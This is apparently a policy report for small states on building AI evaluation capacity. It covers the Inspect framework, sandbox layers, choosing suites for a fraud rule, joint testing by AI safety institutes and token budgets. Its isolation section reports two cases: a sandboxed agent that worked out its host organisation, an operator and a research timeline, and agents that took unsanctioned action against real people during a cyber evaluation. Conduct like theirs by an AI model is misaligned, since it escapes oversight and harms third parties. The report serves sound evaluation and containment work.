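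In November 2024 the AI Security Institute counted more than 50 contributors and said they included other AI safety institutes. By June 2026 there were more than 240. This number is easier to verify than most of the other claims because the code is public. But it measures interest among programmers, and someone who corrected a single line may count as much as someone who wrote a major feature.

A small state has two practical reasons to care how widely the software is used. When there are many users, other people find the errors first, and there is good evidence for this. Partners that use the same software can also exchange tests and logs without converting them. A newcomer can find out which software its likely partners use by asking the two or three institutes it most wants to work with.

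### Licence, control and the loss of British funding

Inspect has an MIT licence, so anyone may use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Allaire argued that openness also helps sceptical policymakers trust the results, because independent researchers can examine the methods. But the licence excludes any warranty, so if an error in Inspect leads a regulator to fine the wrong company, the regulator can't hold the developers in London responsible. It should record which version it used and test each scorer on answers it has already marked by hand.

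AISI still controls the main program, but part of the work has moved outside government. Allaire is now a founder of Meridian Labs. According to AISI's list of extensions, Meridian maintains tools for analysing and displaying results, as well as one of the sandbox packages. AISI maintains the packages for Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, and for Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. If the UK withdrew, some people who know Inspect in detail would still be working on it, at least as long as Meridian could pay them.

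The connections to AI companies would probably stop working first, because each company changes its interface when it likes. A programmer in another country could repair these one at a time. Simple scorers would last for years, since comparing two numbers doesn't go out of date.

The sandboxes, however, might seem to work normally while newly discovered weaknesses went unrepaired. Docker's makers would continue to fix Docker, but not the code that connects Inspect to it. A country with only a private copy of Inspect could continue its question-and-answer tests, but should stop testing capable agents unless it had someone to maintain that connecting code.

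The private copy should also include the other software that Inspect needs and the templates for its sandboxes. Inspect can use templates already on the machine, even without an internet connection. An institute could check whether its copy is complete by disconnecting one computer for a day and trying to run an old test.

### Five layers of infrastructure

AISI published its Engineering Playbook in June 2026, after two years of building its own test systems. The playbook divides the work into five layers, and other institutes can adopt one without the rest. When AISI announced the playbook, it named free software only for the first two layers, Evaluate and Isolate.

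| Layer | Purpose | Free code named at launch | Advice | Still to buy or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Write, run and score tests | Inspect and a library of ready-made tests | How to make results reproducible | Local questions, people to read the logs |
| Isolate | Keep agents away from other systems | Packages for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox | How much isolation each test needs | Separate machines, security staff |
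| Connect | Control and record calls to AI companies | None | How to audit use and limit spending | Tokens, accounts, agreements on access |
| Run | Give researchers a place to work | None | How to organise machines, data and computing power | Computers or cloud services, an administrator |
| Scale | Host the largest open-weight models | None | How to run them on a supercomputer | Specialised chips, or time on someone else's |

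Connect matters once an institute tests agents, because they can use far more tokens than simple questions. Suppose the hundred medicine questions need 500 tokens each. Running them three times on six models takes 900,000 tokens, which would cost $9 at an invented price of $10 per million. A hundred agent tasks at a million tokens each, run the same way, would cost $18,000. If every researcher had a separate account, the institute might not notice a runaway test until the bill came. If all calls go through one point, the institute can set a limit there and see who spent what.

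However, an institute that sets a low limit to save money may stop its agents too early and report that a model can't do something it can. In 2026 AISI found that giving agents more computing power in a test changed both their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Institutes can save money more safely by not repeating questions whose results are already clear. AISI's free tool, optstop, ends the repeats once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

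The Run layer is the everyday working environment. It consists of a machine for each researcher, the data, the computing power and a way to turn an experiment into an application that others can use. Even an institute of five people will probably need a few machines of its own and part of an administrator's time. Its ministry may not allow staff to install Python packages on shared computers or use them to send thousands of questions to a foreign company, and it would be unwise to test agents on those computers in any case.

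Scale is the easiest layer for a small state to skip. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its files alone. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the institute would need at least 13 chips. It can pay a hosting company far less to run the model, but it then risks testing a weakened version. For a result that it plans to enforce, it could rent the chips for a few days and run the original files.

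### The rising cost of isolation

In August 2025 AISI was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also preparing for models that would deliberately attack their sandboxes. In March 2026 it released a test of whether agents can break out of containers. A month later it described an agent it had placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation it was in and one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

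In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered during a routine cyber evaluation that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. It published an incident report. On 1 October it described how it had since changed the security of its tests and acknowledged that some work remained.

AISI has more money and more engineers than any institute a small state could build, and it helped create the sandbox software that others download. A small institute using the same software should expect no better protection than AISI gets. It is also less likely to notice when something goes wrong, because its staff can't read every log while a test is running.

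Isolation takes a fixed amount of staff time, like the rest of the infrastructure. One full-time security engineer would raise the infrastructure work in the earlier example from 24 to 36 staff-months, and the total with shared tools from 75 to 87. Free code doesn't reduce this work, because the engineer has to configure, update and monitor one particular set of machines.

The amount of isolation needed depends heavily on the test. AISI's sandboxing guide covers which tools the model can use, how well the host computer is protected, and which networks the model can reach. The medicine questions don't need a sandbox because the model only returns text. The agent that summarises complaints needs imitation files, an imitation mail server and a container without internet access, all on a computer with no link to the ministry's network.

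Cyber tests need much more. The agent needs something to attack, so testers usually build a small network of target machines inside the sandbox. The whole network should be virtual machines with no route to the outside, and someone should monitor the test and be able to stop it. A country that can't provide someone to do this should leave cyber tests to its partners.

For the tests in between, the institute can rent sandboxes. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* describes a free package that runs each problem in a sandbox at a cloud company, either Daytona or Modal, while Inspect runs on the institute's own computer. The institute needs an account but no cluster of its own. This would suit the complaints test, which contains only imitation data. It would be a poor choice for testing dangerous capabilities, because the test material would be on a private company's computers and the institute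 could not inspect the protection around it.

AISI intends its guide to help a senior official and a technical lead decide on each evaluation. In an institute of five people, one person may fill both roles and approve their own settings. The national cyber security agency could review the settings instead. It should know about agent tests beforehand in any case, because an outside organisation would probably call the agency if an agent reached that organisation's systems.

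## Choosing tasks from common suites

Once Inspect and a sandbox are working, the institute needs tasks to run. A pharmacist could write the hundred medicine questions in a few days. A test of whether an agent can break into a computer network takes specialists far longer to write, and few small states employ any. Starting from published tasks is usually cheaper, as long as someone checks that they measure what the regulator wants to know.

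### What there is to borrow

Inspect Evals, a free library of tests written for Inspect, is the obvious place to look. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced it in 2024 with dozens of tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reported more than 70 by July 2025, and the AI Security Institute reported more than 200 in June 2026. Each test includes its questions, solver and scorer, so a tester can run it by naming it in the `inspect eval` command.

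The subjects in UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* range from school mathematics to website hacking and gender stereotypes. A few tests are local, such as one that uses Thailand's national school exams and one that asks about Ugandan culture, including traditional medicine and the economy.

Generality Labs, a non-profit in London, now maintains the library, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Arcadia Impact managed it earlier and aimed to deal quickly with problems and proposed changes from outside users, according to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*. By November 2026, however, the maintainers accepted code changes only from people they had approved in advance. Anyone else who finds an error has to report it and upload Inspect logs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers then judge how serious it is.

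Outside authors can also list their own tests in a register, which links to code they keep elsewhere. A small state could publish a test in its own language this way. A regulator that uses a test from the register should find out who has checked it, because the code is outside the main library.

Some suites exist in more than one version. *Evals*, UK AISI's catalogue of tests, lists a set of computer science problems called Frontier-CS twice, once with 238 problems and once with 172. The shorter version leaves out 66 research problems and keeps only the algorithmic ones. Two countries could therefore both report a Frontier-CS score after running different tests.

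The tests need only modest equipment. UK AISI recommends 100 GB of free disk space, and most tests need only half a gigabyte of memory, though some agent tests need up to 32 GB. Staff can download the datasets on one computer and copy them to another without an internet connection. They should keep copies anyway, where the licence allows it, because data hosted by others can become unavailable. One suite in the library lost its 12,500 mathematics problems after an American education company made a copyright complaint.

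Moonshot also includes many public test sets, and the Network's *Best Practice* refers testers to both frameworks. With hundreds of tests available, an institute could easily pick one because it is famous or easy to run, so *Best Practice* has testers start with their reason for testing.

### Matching a suite to a rule on fraud

Suppose a country's law forbids companies to offer the public a chatbot that helps with fraud. The regulator has received complaints about one chatbot and must decide whether to open an investigation. It decides in advance that it will investigate if the chatbot helps with more than 5% of fraudulent requests. (The threshold and the results below are invented.)

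The next step is to define what the test should measure. "Helps with fraud" is too vague, because a model could refuse, explain in general terms how scams work, or write a scam letter that is ready to send. The regulator might count only replies that someone could use, with little further work, to trick a victim out of money. *Best Practice* also advises testers to state what they leave out and to measure each ability separately. Here, staff would record whether the model agreed to help and then whether its help was any good, because a model that writes useless scam letters needs a different response from one that writes convincing ones.

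Some testers write down a risk model, which is a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. The AI Security Institute reported that when Network members met AI companies, they left open whether every evaluation needs one. A risk model would help in this case. If the main danger is a large number of convincing fake letters from the tax office, the test has to use the national language and the real tax office's name. An English test about fake investment schemes would miss most of that danger.

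Staff then survey the published suites and write down what they expect each one to measure. Inspect Evals has at least three that relate to fraud.

| Suite | What happens in the test | Fit with the rule | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | A model answers prompts in risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies | Direct, for the prompts about fraud | Many prompts concern other risks, and the regulations are mostly foreign |
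| AgentHarm | An agent receives malicious requests, some of them for fraud | Direct, if the product is an agent | The chatbot may have no tools |
| Make Me Pay | A "con-artist" model tries to persuade a "mark" model to donate money | Indirect | The score depends on how gullible the mark is |

Make Me Pay is probably the worst choice for this decision, although it sounds closest to real fraud. The con artist may get the money because it was persuasive or because the mark was easy to fool, and the mark is a language model, which may be fooled by different things from a pensioner. The test also begins after the model has agreed to play a con artist, while the law is about whether a chatbot agrees to help a criminal. AIR-Bench fits better if the chatbot only writes text, and AgentHarm if it can also send emails or open accounts.

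Catalogue descriptions aren't enough to choose a task, so someone has to read the prompts. For example, a reader with a background in fraud investigation would notice prompts that no criminal would send, or that ask for something legal. Staff should also check how the task is scored. *Best Practice* warns that automation tempts testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. A program can count replies that begin with "I can't help with that", but a person has to judge, for at least a sample of the replies, whether a fake tax letter would convince anyone.

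A suite is saturated when the best models all score too high for it to tell them apart. If every well-known chatbot refuses every fraud prompt in AIR-Bench, the suite can't rank them, but it might still identify a model that doesn't refuse them. Staff can check this by running the prompts on an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If that model passes too, the suite or its scorer is useless for this purpose.

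Contamination is a more serious problem. The prompts are public, so a developer may have trained its model to refuse exactly these sentences. Staff could rewrite 30 of them with new names, amounts and excuses. If the chatbot refuses the originals but helps with the rewritten ones, its score on the public prompts is too favourable.

The number of prompts needed depends on the threshold. If the chatbot helped with 5% of requests, the chance that it would refuse all of n randomly chosen prompts would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. So if the chatbot refused all 59 prompts, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that it helps with less than 5% of requests of this kind.

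A suite can provide fewer usable questions than its size suggests. To find out what a model can do at its best, testers try different wordings and settings, and they must then use different questions for the final score. As a starting point, *Best Practice* suggests using 70–80% of the questions for this tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Out of 100 fraud prompts, perhaps 25 would remain. Even if the chatbot refused all 25, the true rate at which it complies with such prompts could still be as high as 11%. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more than the split.

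In this case, *Best Practice* covers the choice of a test better than the rest of the work. It does not cover agent tests, refusal tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, and each of the three fraud suites falls into at least one of these groups. A regulator can use the paper's steps to select a test, but it has no agreed international guidance on how to run that test.

### Starting small

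The regulator has now settled which decision the test will inform and which result would change that decision. It can follow the rest of the advice from INESIA, France's institute, by starting with a light test.

For the fraud rule, a light test could use 60 prompts from AIR-Bench, rewritten to avoid contamination, and would need no sandbox. At 1,000 tokens per prompt and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the model usage would cost 60 cents. Most of the expense would be the day or two of staff time needed to read the replies.

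If the chatbot refuses all 60, the regulator can close the case or move on to a more urgent complaint. It should record that it did not test long conversations or deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, since the UK AI Security Institute reports that INESIA also asks testers to state their limitations. If the chatbot helps with 4 of the 60, the measured rate is 6.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 16%. That range is too wide to support a finding against the company, but the result justifies a larger test.

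The regulator might then write 300 new prompts with the police fraud unit. If the chatbot helped with 27 of these, or 9%, the plausible range would be about 6% to 13%, all of it above the threshold. It would make sense to pay for an agent test only at this stage, and only if the product can act as an agent.

A percentage may be the wrong standard for some failures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends that testers identify failures they would not accept however well the system does overall. A single working imitation of the tax office's payment page might be one. If the regulator found one in the first 60 replies, it could investigate.

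The order of the tests matters because their costs differ widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine suites. The average was less than $2 a run, but some cases are expensive. Running GAIA once on an advanced model can cost $2,829. GAIA is a suite of assistant tasks that is also in Inspect Evals. In another project, the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on the agent's setup.

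A light test can miss a problem that only a deep one would find. A chatbot that refuses a direct request may help after twenty friendly messages, but a tester following INESIA's approach would stop at the refusal. The regulator could guard against this by choosing one product a year at random and testing it thoroughly, whatever the light test found.

For further advice on scarce resources, the Network refers testers to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026), which deals with a slightly different question. The paper, as Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* explains, sets out a three-step test of whether requiring an evaluation is proportionate to the burden on the developer, including computing costs, development work and disruption. This is more useful to a regulator that wants to order a company to run an evaluation than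 to one that has three staff and must decide which evaluation to run itself.

### When a shared task is wrong

Suppose whoever wrote the medicine questions forgot that the patient takes two doses a day and entered 20 instead of 10 as the correct answer to the first question. Every country that borrows the suite will then mark the right answer wrong. If ten countries report the same false failure, their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

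Errors like this can survive careful checking. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from 12 public Python projects, and automatic tests check a model's repairs to the code. Software engineers had confirmed that each problem was solvable, but in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

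Those 82 problems are about 16% of the suite. If their tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect model would score about 84%. The actual maximum could be higher, because a faulty test may reject one correct repair and accept another. It could also be lower, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed, and some of the other 362 may have faults. OpenAI also found that advanced models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Because these errors work in opposite directions, adding a fixed number of points can't correct an old score.

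A suite can stay in catalogues long after such a finding. In June 2026 UK AISI's catalogue still listed SWE-bench Verified without mentioning the audit, so a small institute that chose from the catalogue alone would not have known about it. A small institute should search for recent criticism of a suite before using it, which takes about an hour.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found even more errors in FrontierMath, its own suite of advanced mathematics problems. The corrected version of June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The hardest level now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private, so few outsiders could have pointed out the mistakes.

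Sharing also helps here, because one repair can serve every user. If a country corrects the medicine answer from 20 to 10 and the maintainers accept the change, the other nine countries get it with their next update. They can then rescore their old logs. But someone has to tell them about the correction, and each country has to record which version of the suite it used.

Reporting an error to the maintainers of Inspect Evals can be awkward for a regulator because they ask for logs. A log from a live investigation contains the replies of the company's model and possibly confidential settings. The regulator can instead run the faulty question on an open-weight model and upload that log.

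Countries can also easily divide the work of checking for errors. If 10% of a suite's tasks are faulty, someone who reads 30 tasks chosen at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty task, provided the faults are noticeable. Ten countries could check all of SWE-bench Verified by each reading a different 50 tasks. They should start with the tasks that strong models fail, as OpenAI did, but also check some that every model passes, because a test that accepts wrong answers harms a regulator as much as one that rejects correct answers, and people who want high scores have no reason to report it.

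### Open tasks and secret tasks

Publishing a task lets other countries use it and find its mistakes, but it also lets developers train on it and may give criminals useful information. The Canadian government's exceptions to openness include dangerous datasets, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training data.

What testers share should also depend on who receives it. The public needs enough to understand a result, and a developer needs the details of a weakness to fix it. Governments and designated evaluation networks can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. When testers must withhold a dataset, the Canadian institute suggests they describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps add some artificial examples.

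The exceptions need judgement, as in the case of fraud. A criminal would learn almost nothing from a prompt that asks for a fake tax letter. The letter the model writes is more dangerous, and so is a trick that reliably makes the model comply. The regulator could publish many of its prompts and keep the logs confidential.

To deal with test questions leaking into training data, the Canadian institute proposes keeping some questions private. Suppose testers have 1,000 medical questions, publish 300 chosen at random and keep the other 700 private. If a model later scores 90% on the public questions and 78% on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. The 78% is then the better estimate of what the model can do.

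The Canadian institute says testers still disagree about how much of a test to keep private. It argues that a small private set isn't enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. It also considers impartial third parties, including the Network's members, suitable to hold the private questions.

When a tester sends a private question to a model hosted by a company, the company receives it. If the company stores the question and later trains on it, the question is no longer private. *Best Practice* notes that providers differ in how they retain data, so the institute should agree on retention terms with the provider in writing before the first run. This problem doesn't arise when the institute runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

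| Arrangement | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Everyone sees the questions, and one institute scores the replies | Developers can work out many answers themselves, and a refusal test has no secret answer |
| Access for trusted members | Institutes exchange the full tasks under an agreement | Countries outside the group get nothing, and one leak affects all members |
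| Rotating items | Testers regularly replace old questions with new ones | Someone must keep writing questions, and scores from different years are harder to compare |
| Public stand-ins | Testers publish harmless questions that indicate dangerous knowledge | The score measures the danger only indirectly |

Several suites already work in one of these ways. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps the prompts it uses for official grades private and publishes only a sample. LiveBench, which is in Inspect Evals, regularly adds new questions. Their answers are objective, so it doesn't need a judge model to grade responses. Inspect Evals also includes 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cyber attacks.

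Access for trusted members would help most with dangerous subjects, but it depends on the countries that hold the best tests. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that it was in the two institutes' own interest to share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Under such a policy, even a member couldn't be sure of receiving a particular test. A small state outside the Network would need a separate agreement with one of its members.

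A small state can offer its partners tests in its own language. Large institutes have little reason to write fraud prompts in Icelandic or Maltese, but a developer that sells its chatbot everywhere has to deal with both languages. The state could write 200 such prompts, keep 150 of them private, and exchange those with two or three partners for tests it could not build itself. It should choose partners that will also report the mistakes they find.

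## Getting the same result from the same test in different countries

Two countries can run the same tasks on the same model and still get different scores. If they average those scores without finding out why they differ, the result describes neither test. In two joint testing exercises, network members looked for the causes of such differences, using school mathematics and reading questions in 2024 and hacking tasks in 2025.

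### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public test suites. Their specialists met every week and recorded the settings they chose. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the purpose was to learn how to test together, so it didn't matter that some of the suites were probably saturated.

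The GSM8K suite contains primary-school mathematics word problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The Singaporean team still measured a score of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK team and 96.4% for the American team.

The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's replies together. They found that their programs picked out the final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on reply length. Either difference can make a correct answer count as wrong. In the medicine example, the model might work through the problem and reach "10 days" in its last line. If the limit cuts the reply off one line earlier, or the program takes the first number it finds, the model scores 0. After the correction, Singapore's score rose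 to 96.2%.

Reading a few of the failed replies would probably have revealed the problem. In Singapore's first run, 10.1% of the answers failed, compared with 3.8% after the correction. If the correction turned no successes into failures, the test rather than the model caused about 62% of the original failures. Someone who read five failed replies at random would then have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

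Another suite, SQuAD2.0, gives the model a passage and a question about it. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, so the suite also shows whether the model makes one up. Its score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) with recall R (the share of the correct answer's words that the model used):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "10 days" and the model replies "10 days in total", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. An instruction to answer as briefly as possible could raise F1 to 1 without improving the model's understanding.

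The British team gave the model basic instructions without examples and measured 73.3. Singapore's team added four examples and measured 77.5. The American team used no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this suite, and measured 82.7. The scores remained different because the teams had chosen different prompts, and there was no error to correct.

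Only the American team ran the third suite, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team wrote its worked examples in English for every language. Members thought examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently, so the English examples may account for part of the gap.

### What the gaps would do to a pass mark

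Suppose a law allows schools to use a model only if it reaches a certain score on a named test. The table applies two possible pass marks, 80 and 95, to the pilot's results.

| Suite and tester | Score | Pass mark of 80 | Pass mark of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Singapore, first result | 89.9 | Pass | Fail |
| GSM8K, Singapore, corrected | 96.2 | Pass | Pass |
| GSM8K, UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | Pass | Fail, but too close to call |
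| GSM8K, US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | Pass | Pass |
| SQuAD2.0, UK | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Fail | Fail |
| SQuAD2.0, Singapore | 77.5 | Fail | Fail |
| SQuAD2.0, US | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Pass | Fail |

If the pass mark on GSM8K had been 95, Singapore would have banned the model and then had to withdraw the ban. The margins match the standard errors for a test with GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so the plausible range for the British score is about 93.6 to 96.0. Because that range includes the pass mark, a British regulator could not defend either banning or allowing the model on that evidence.

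On SQuAD2.0, the pass mark of 80 falls between the American score and the other two. The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, far more than chance could explain. The company would quote the American result and its critics would quote the British one, even though both tests were competently done.

If 80 were instead the maximum score allowed on a test of a dangerous ability, only the American team would have caught the violation. A tester who puts little work into the prompt makes the model look weaker, and therefore safer, on such a test. The rule therefore has to state whether it applies to ordinary use or to the best performance a tester can get.

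### Scoring must match, prompts may differ

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes the same distinction in *Best Practice*. Testers should always score replies with the same criteria and the same program or judge model. Otherwise, differences in their results may come from the scoring. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

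Two countries testing whether a chatbot gives parents correct medicine doses should both ask in the plain words a parent would use, without adding instructions to reason carefully. If they want to measure the most help a model can give a fraudster, each may adjust its prompts to the model, because a prompt that suits one model can work badly on another. They should still agree beforehand on what counts as a usable scam letter.

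By this standard, the three SQuAD2.0 scores do not all measure the same thing, because the British and Singaporean teams tested the model with little help and the American team tested it with a lot. The members' remedy in the pilot was to report the range of scores across prompting strategies.

A model's best performance is harder to compare than its performance in ordinary use, because it depends on how much time the tester has. An institute with two days to write prompts will usually get weaker performance from the model than one with two months. Partners can reduce this disadvantage by sharing their prompts and trying all of them on new questions. A small institute could then start from the best prompt any partner has found, which may save it more work than a copy of the software would.

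Keeping scoring consistent also takes care when a judge model does it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 complete runs of LiveMCPBench, a suite of 95 tasks that require tools, all with the same configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, averaging 69.4% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. In each run, the agent took different routes and the judge model wrote new scoring criteria for every task.

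If two countries each ran this suite once, their scores would typically differ by about 5.4 × √2 = 7.6 points by chance alone, and a gap of 15 points would not be very surprising. With a pass mark of 70, the chance of passing would be roughly even. Countries can remove part of this variation by writing the criteria once and giving every judge the same copy. They don't need a judge model where an ordinary program can check the outcome, such as whether the agent sent the right file.

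### The hacking tasks of July 2025

In the Network's third joint exercise, Singapore led a strand on fraud and data leaks, and the UK led one on cyber security. The members published the results on 17 July 2025, around the time of a meeting in Vancouver. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), its AI Office ran the cyber tests with the British and Australian institutes. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped only with the analysis.

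*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three members tested two open-weight models, called Model E and Model F, on Cybench and InterCode. In both suites, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, for instance by breaking a code or getting into a program. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 tasks, most of them easier. The American institute, which was not a participant, wrote the version of Cybench that the teams used.

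All three members started from the same baseline settings. Each agent had ten attempts at every task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, was 0.7. The members then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Values | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 | One model did worse at high values, the other hardly changed |
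| Token limit | 2.5 million, 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | 10, with smaller numbers estimated from these | Uncertainty stopped falling after about 5 |
| Prompt | Baseline and two with more guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | All, no Python tool, no command-line tools | No significant effect |

To separate these effects from differences between tasks, the analysts used HiBayES, statistical software from the British institute. Its models are hierarchical, meaning they group attempts by task and tasks by suite. If an agent fails one very hard task ten times, this grouping keeps the failures from counting as ten independent signs of weakness. The models are also Bayesian. The analysts began by assuming that a setting probably had no effect, then updated that assumption using the data. The best-fitting model used a beta-binomial distribution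 for the number of successes in ten attempts, which is like counting heads in ten tosses of a coin whose bias is uncertain.

The choice of test suite affected scores the most. At temperature 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode and 10.5% of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Two countries could therefore report "hacking scores" for Model E that differ by 57 points, without either making a mistake, if one used InterCode and the other used Cybench.

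Some settings changed the cost of the test more than the score. When the members removed the Python tool, the agents usually found another way to run Python, but on InterCode, Model E's token use rose 13-fold and Model F's rose 120-fold. A country that compared only the final scores would miss the increase and might run out of money before finishing the suite.

The published findings disagree about which model got worse as the temperature rose. The detailed analysis names Model E, but the list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this. The detailed analysis is probably right, because separate data on the agents' tool use show Model E trying a growing number of different actions while its score fell.

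The same temperature also produced different amounts of randomness in different models. Model F's choice of each token was limited to the 64 most likely, and then to the most likely of those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits. Seah and colleagues think this may be why temperature affected Model F less. Countries that agree on a temperature should therefore also agree on these two limits, which are called top_k and top_p in most software.

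Faults in the sandbox and task instructions also affected the scores. In one InterCode task, the agent had to download a file, but the sandbox could not find the web address. Both models failed all ten attempts, though the analysts could open the file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Better agents might have worked around most of these problems, so the percentages don't show how many points the models lost.

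A second country with an open internet connection would have scored higher on the download task, but its sandbox would have been less secure. It is safer to put a copy of the file in every country's sandbox. Someone should also run a known solution to each task before the test to check that an agent could succeed.

### Five attempts or ten

The baseline was expensive. At most, one model in one setting would use

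119 tasks × 10 attempts × 2.5 million tokens = 2.975 billion tokens

The members found that extra tokens brought little benefit beyond 1 million per attempt, and that uncertainty hardly fell after five attempts. A test with these lower limits would use at most

119 × 5 × 1 million = 595 million tokens

That is a fifth of the original amount. The actual saving depends on the model, because an agent that succeeds or gives up early never reaches the limit. Model F often gave up. Model E tended to repeat plans that had already failed, and it used all 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench.

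A short calculation shows why more attempts soon stop helping. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of attempts at the 79 InterCode tasks. The variance of a single result is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Assume that 0.16 of this comes from some tasks being harder than others and 0.08 from luck (the split is invented). With k attempts per task, the standard error is

√((0.16 + 0.08/k) / 79)

This gives 5.5 percentage points for one attempt per task, 4.7 for five and 4.6 for ten. Doubling the number of tasks, with five attempts each, would reduce it to 3.3 points. A tester who wrongly treated all 790 attempts as independent would report 1.7 points and be far too confident.

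When two countries run the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel out of the gap between their scores, leaving only chance variation between attempts. With k attempts per task, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.08 / 79k), or 2.0 points with five attempts and 1.4 with ten. Five attempts are therefore enough to estimate a model's ability, but ten may be worth running when a partner wants to check a result closely.

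### Newer agents need larger budgets

The limit of 1 million tokens is probably out of date for hacking tests. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with the security company Irregular on models from November 2025 and earlier. The newer models made good use of token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

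Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. In UK AISI's example, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. If a law restricted models that succeed in more than 10% of attempts, this model would exceed that threshold at about 4 million tokens. A country that stopped testing at 2 million tokens would therefore approve a model that fails the same test in a country that allowed 5 million.

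UK AISI's later results in *More compute, more capability* support this. The paper measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes four times out of five. On narrow cyber tasks, the best recent models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend in progress was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so two institutes could disagree about how fast AI is improving because they set different token limits.

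Other tests need much smaller token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on suites in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Larger budgets helped a lot on some of these, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The same would probably be true of the medicine questions. Some hacking tasks have also become too easy to need a larger budget. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest narrow tasks with only 2.5 million tokens.

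No single token limit suits every test, but countries can compare results without using the same one. In the 2025 exercise, the analysts estimated the effect of smaller budgets from existing runs by counting an attempt as a success only if the agent had finished within the smaller budget. A country that allows 50 million tokens can likewise work out its score at 5 million and compare it with the score of a partner that stopped there. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit, which may not be true if it can see how many tokens it has left.

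McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. The countries also have to agree on how many answers an agent may submit and whether it is told if they are correct. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, repeated submissions improved scores on every suite, and feedback made a particular difference on two of them.

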